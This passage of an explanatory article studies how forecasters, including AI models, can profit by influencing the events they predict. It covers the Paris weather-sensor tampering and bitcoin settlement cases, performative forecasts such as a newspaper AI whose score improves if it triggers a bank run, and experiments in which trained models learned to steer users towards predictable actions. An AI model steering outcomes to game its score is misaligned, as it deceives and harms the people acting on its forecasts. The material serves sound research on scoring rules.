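How much a trader can make this way depends on the market's liquidity. Suppose every 100 contracts bought move the price by 1 cent. A trader who is certain to delay the release can buy 9,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents and make $4,050. One who is certain to release it on time can buy only 1,000 contracts, at an average of 95 cents, and make $50. With ten times the liquidity, the profits rise to $40,500 and $500. A contest organiser may prefer liquid markets because their prices are harder to distort, but anyone who can change the event can also make more money in them.

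The Brier score has no such multiplier. Making an uncertain event certain improves an honest forecaster's expected score by at most 0.25, however much other people have bet on it. If an organiser pays $100 per point, guaranteeing the software release is worth $9. A market-relative Brier score favours surprises, as trading does, but it can't exceed 1 on any question.

### Documented cases

The people with the best information about an event can often influence it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows how a vote is likely to go and can also affect the result. Other bettors can change the recorded outcome if they have access to the instrument that measures it.

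In April 2026, French police investigated suspected tampering with a weather sensor after an unusual Polymarket bet. A trader had bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on 15 April would pass the equivalent of 64°F. The official sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual spike, and the trader made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

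It was one of two successful bets on unexpected Paris temperatures that month, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The police had not established what happened when NPR published its story, but users of online forums suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport.

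The payout implies that the trader paid about half a cent per contract. A forecaster who honestly gave the same outcome a 0.5% chance would have had an expected Brier score of about 0.005, so it would have gained almost nothing by heating a sensor.

There is more evidence for Polymarket's five-minute contracts on whether bitcoin will rise. A trader can buy the cheap side and then buy or sell enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after these contracts launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each five-minute period.

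They classed a five-minute period as manipulated if this late flow was unusually large, regardless of the contract's price or outcome. A side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods and 34% of the time when a late push went against it.

News and hedging are two possible innocent explanations for large late orders, but both seem unlikely here. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by news should last. Traders hedge to offset the risk of their contracts, and a contract that is almost decided has little risk left to offset.

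Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as belonging to likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million during the manipulated periods, when retail traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even the rest of the time. The researchers picked the wallets by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky.

A rule change provides a better test. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average bitcoin price, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. Pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than in ordinary periods. The wallets that Dai and colleagues flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in that time and $8,000 in the 79 days after.

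A longer contract also seems to help. Polymarket's 15-minute contracts had the same settlement rule, but order flow at the close rose by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on the price.

Neither the Paris case nor the bitcoin study shows an AI system tampering with an outcome. The blockchain records which wallets traded, but not who or what controlled them.

### Forecasts that people act on

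A forecaster can also influence an event just by publishing a forecast that people believe. Suppose donors give more to a fundraising campaign when they expect it to succeed. With a forecast of 70%, the campaign has a 70% chance of success, and every 4 points added to the forecast raise that chance by 1 point. A forecast of 80% therefore raises the chance to 72.5%.

The honest forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Forecasting 80% raises the campaign's true probability to 72.5%, which reduces the uncertainty in the outcome from 0.21 to 0.1994. The forecast is then 7.5 points too high, which adds 0.075² = 0.0056 to the expected score. The total is 0.205, so exaggerating gives the lower, better score.

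If each point added to the forecast changes the true probability by a points, the forecast with the best expected Brier score satisfies

p − q = a(p − ½),

unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%. Here q is the true probability after people have reacted. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence or the best forecast is 50%. In the example, a is 0.25 and p is 0.80, which gives the error of 0.075.

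Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. They assume the forecaster knows how people will react but whoever sets the score does not. They call a forecast honest if it is still correct after people react to it. For every strictly proper score, the only honest forecast in some situations doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

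Sometimes more than one forecast would be honest, and the score then influences which future the forecaster prefers. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a 10% chance of a run, the chance becomes 10%, and the same is true of 60% and 90%. The table uses the paper's formula for how readers react.

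| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. Under the log score, it would also do best by encouraging a run, with a forecast of about 97%. A trader whose forecasts people believed could also profit directly from causing a run. If the run contract costs 10 cents, the trader can buy it and then announce that a run is certain, which raises the contract's value to 94.6 cents.

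Market prices may have a similar influence. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research suggesting that prominent signals such as polls can affect political outcomes by changing what people believe, and argues that the same effect is hard to rule out for prices.

### Can a different score fix this?

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the right proper score can make the error as small as anyone likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. The stakes in their score rise exponentially with the forecast.

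To keep the error within 1 point in the fundraising example, such a score would have to weight errors near 75% about 270,000 times as heavily as errors near 25%. A model trained on it would learn very little about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score that achieves this kind of accuracy has similarly uneven stakes. Such a score still favours one honest forecast over another. In the bank example, a score whose stakes rise with the forecast would favour 90%, and one whose stakes fall would favour 10%.

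With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best forecast under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. These were toy examples, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts influence events.

Another approach is to change how the model learns. At each step, the model can take the observed frequency as given and move its forecast towards it, rather than choosing a forecast for its total effect on the score. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% will settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% will settle at 90%. The model ends up forecasting honestly and has no incentive to cause a run, but its starting forecast may still lead to one.

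Training a model on settled questions also prevents its forecasts from affecting the outcomes. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained only on past events may behave differently once it knows that it can influence the outcome, or may search for the forecast with the best expected score.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a simple model of forecasts that influence events, and constructs a class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

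### Bonuses for the outcome the sponsor wants

A sponsor who prefers one outcome can pay forecasters when that outcome happens. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this approach for cases such as a company market on a product release, where forecasters might otherwise profit from sabotage.

Suppose the company in the software example runs a market scoring rule that pays $100 per point of market-relative Brier score. An employee who finds the estimate at 90% can lower it to zero, delay the release and collect $81. If the company also promises each participant a bonus for an on-time release, an employee who sabotages the release gives up a 90% chance of that bonus, so a bonus of more than $90 removes the motive. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still gives the best expected payment.

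The drawback is that bonuses for 20 employees would cost more than $1,800, while an ordinary market scoring rule that opens at 90% pays out at most $81 in total, however many people take part. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, preventing harmful incentives multiplies the sponsor's cost by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters.

Chen and Pennock's *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010) explains that the basic result holds only if the sponsor's preferences are known and each forecaster takes part once. Shi and colleagues extend the result to sponsors whose preferences are uncertain, and find a similar cost. A bonus that would otherwise be large enough would fail if the employee could hold thousands of contracts on a late release elsewhere. Public exchanges also have no single sponsor to decide which outcomes deserve a bonus.

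### Scoring forecasters against one another

If a forecast matters only because someone uses it to make a decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. But the forecaster may then try to steer the decision towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the first plan, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster lies and gives the first plan a 20% chance, but still gives the second its true 25%, the decision-maker picks the second. The expected log score is then −0.56, which is better because the second plan will probably fail and its outcome is therefore easier to predict.

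Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring them against one another, as the peer score does. The decision-maker judges each plan by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster lies about the first plan and the other gives it an honest 50%, the decision-maker still picks the first plan, and the liar scores 0.22 worse than its rival. If both lie, they score the same, and either could do better by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best plan and the forecasters report honestly on it, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this.

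In the software example, however, the peer score gave 230 points for a secret delay. Hudson, by contrast, assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Rivals who knew about the delay would also forecast 0%, so the saboteur would gain nothing. Scoring forecasters against one another therefore removes the reward for influence that everyone can foresee, but not for influence that only one of them knows about. Going by the most favourable forecast is also risky if the forecasters make mistakes, because one overoptimistic forecast can get a bad plan chosen.

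Hudson tested the idea on small models that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. The training deliberately rewarded models for the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. Models trained without the remedy learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions the user chose but less accurate across all eight, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained with the remedy, which scored them against a rival forecast, did not learn to steer the user this way.

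In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Scoring two different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced the steering faster and further than training in which the forecasts no longer affected the user's choice.
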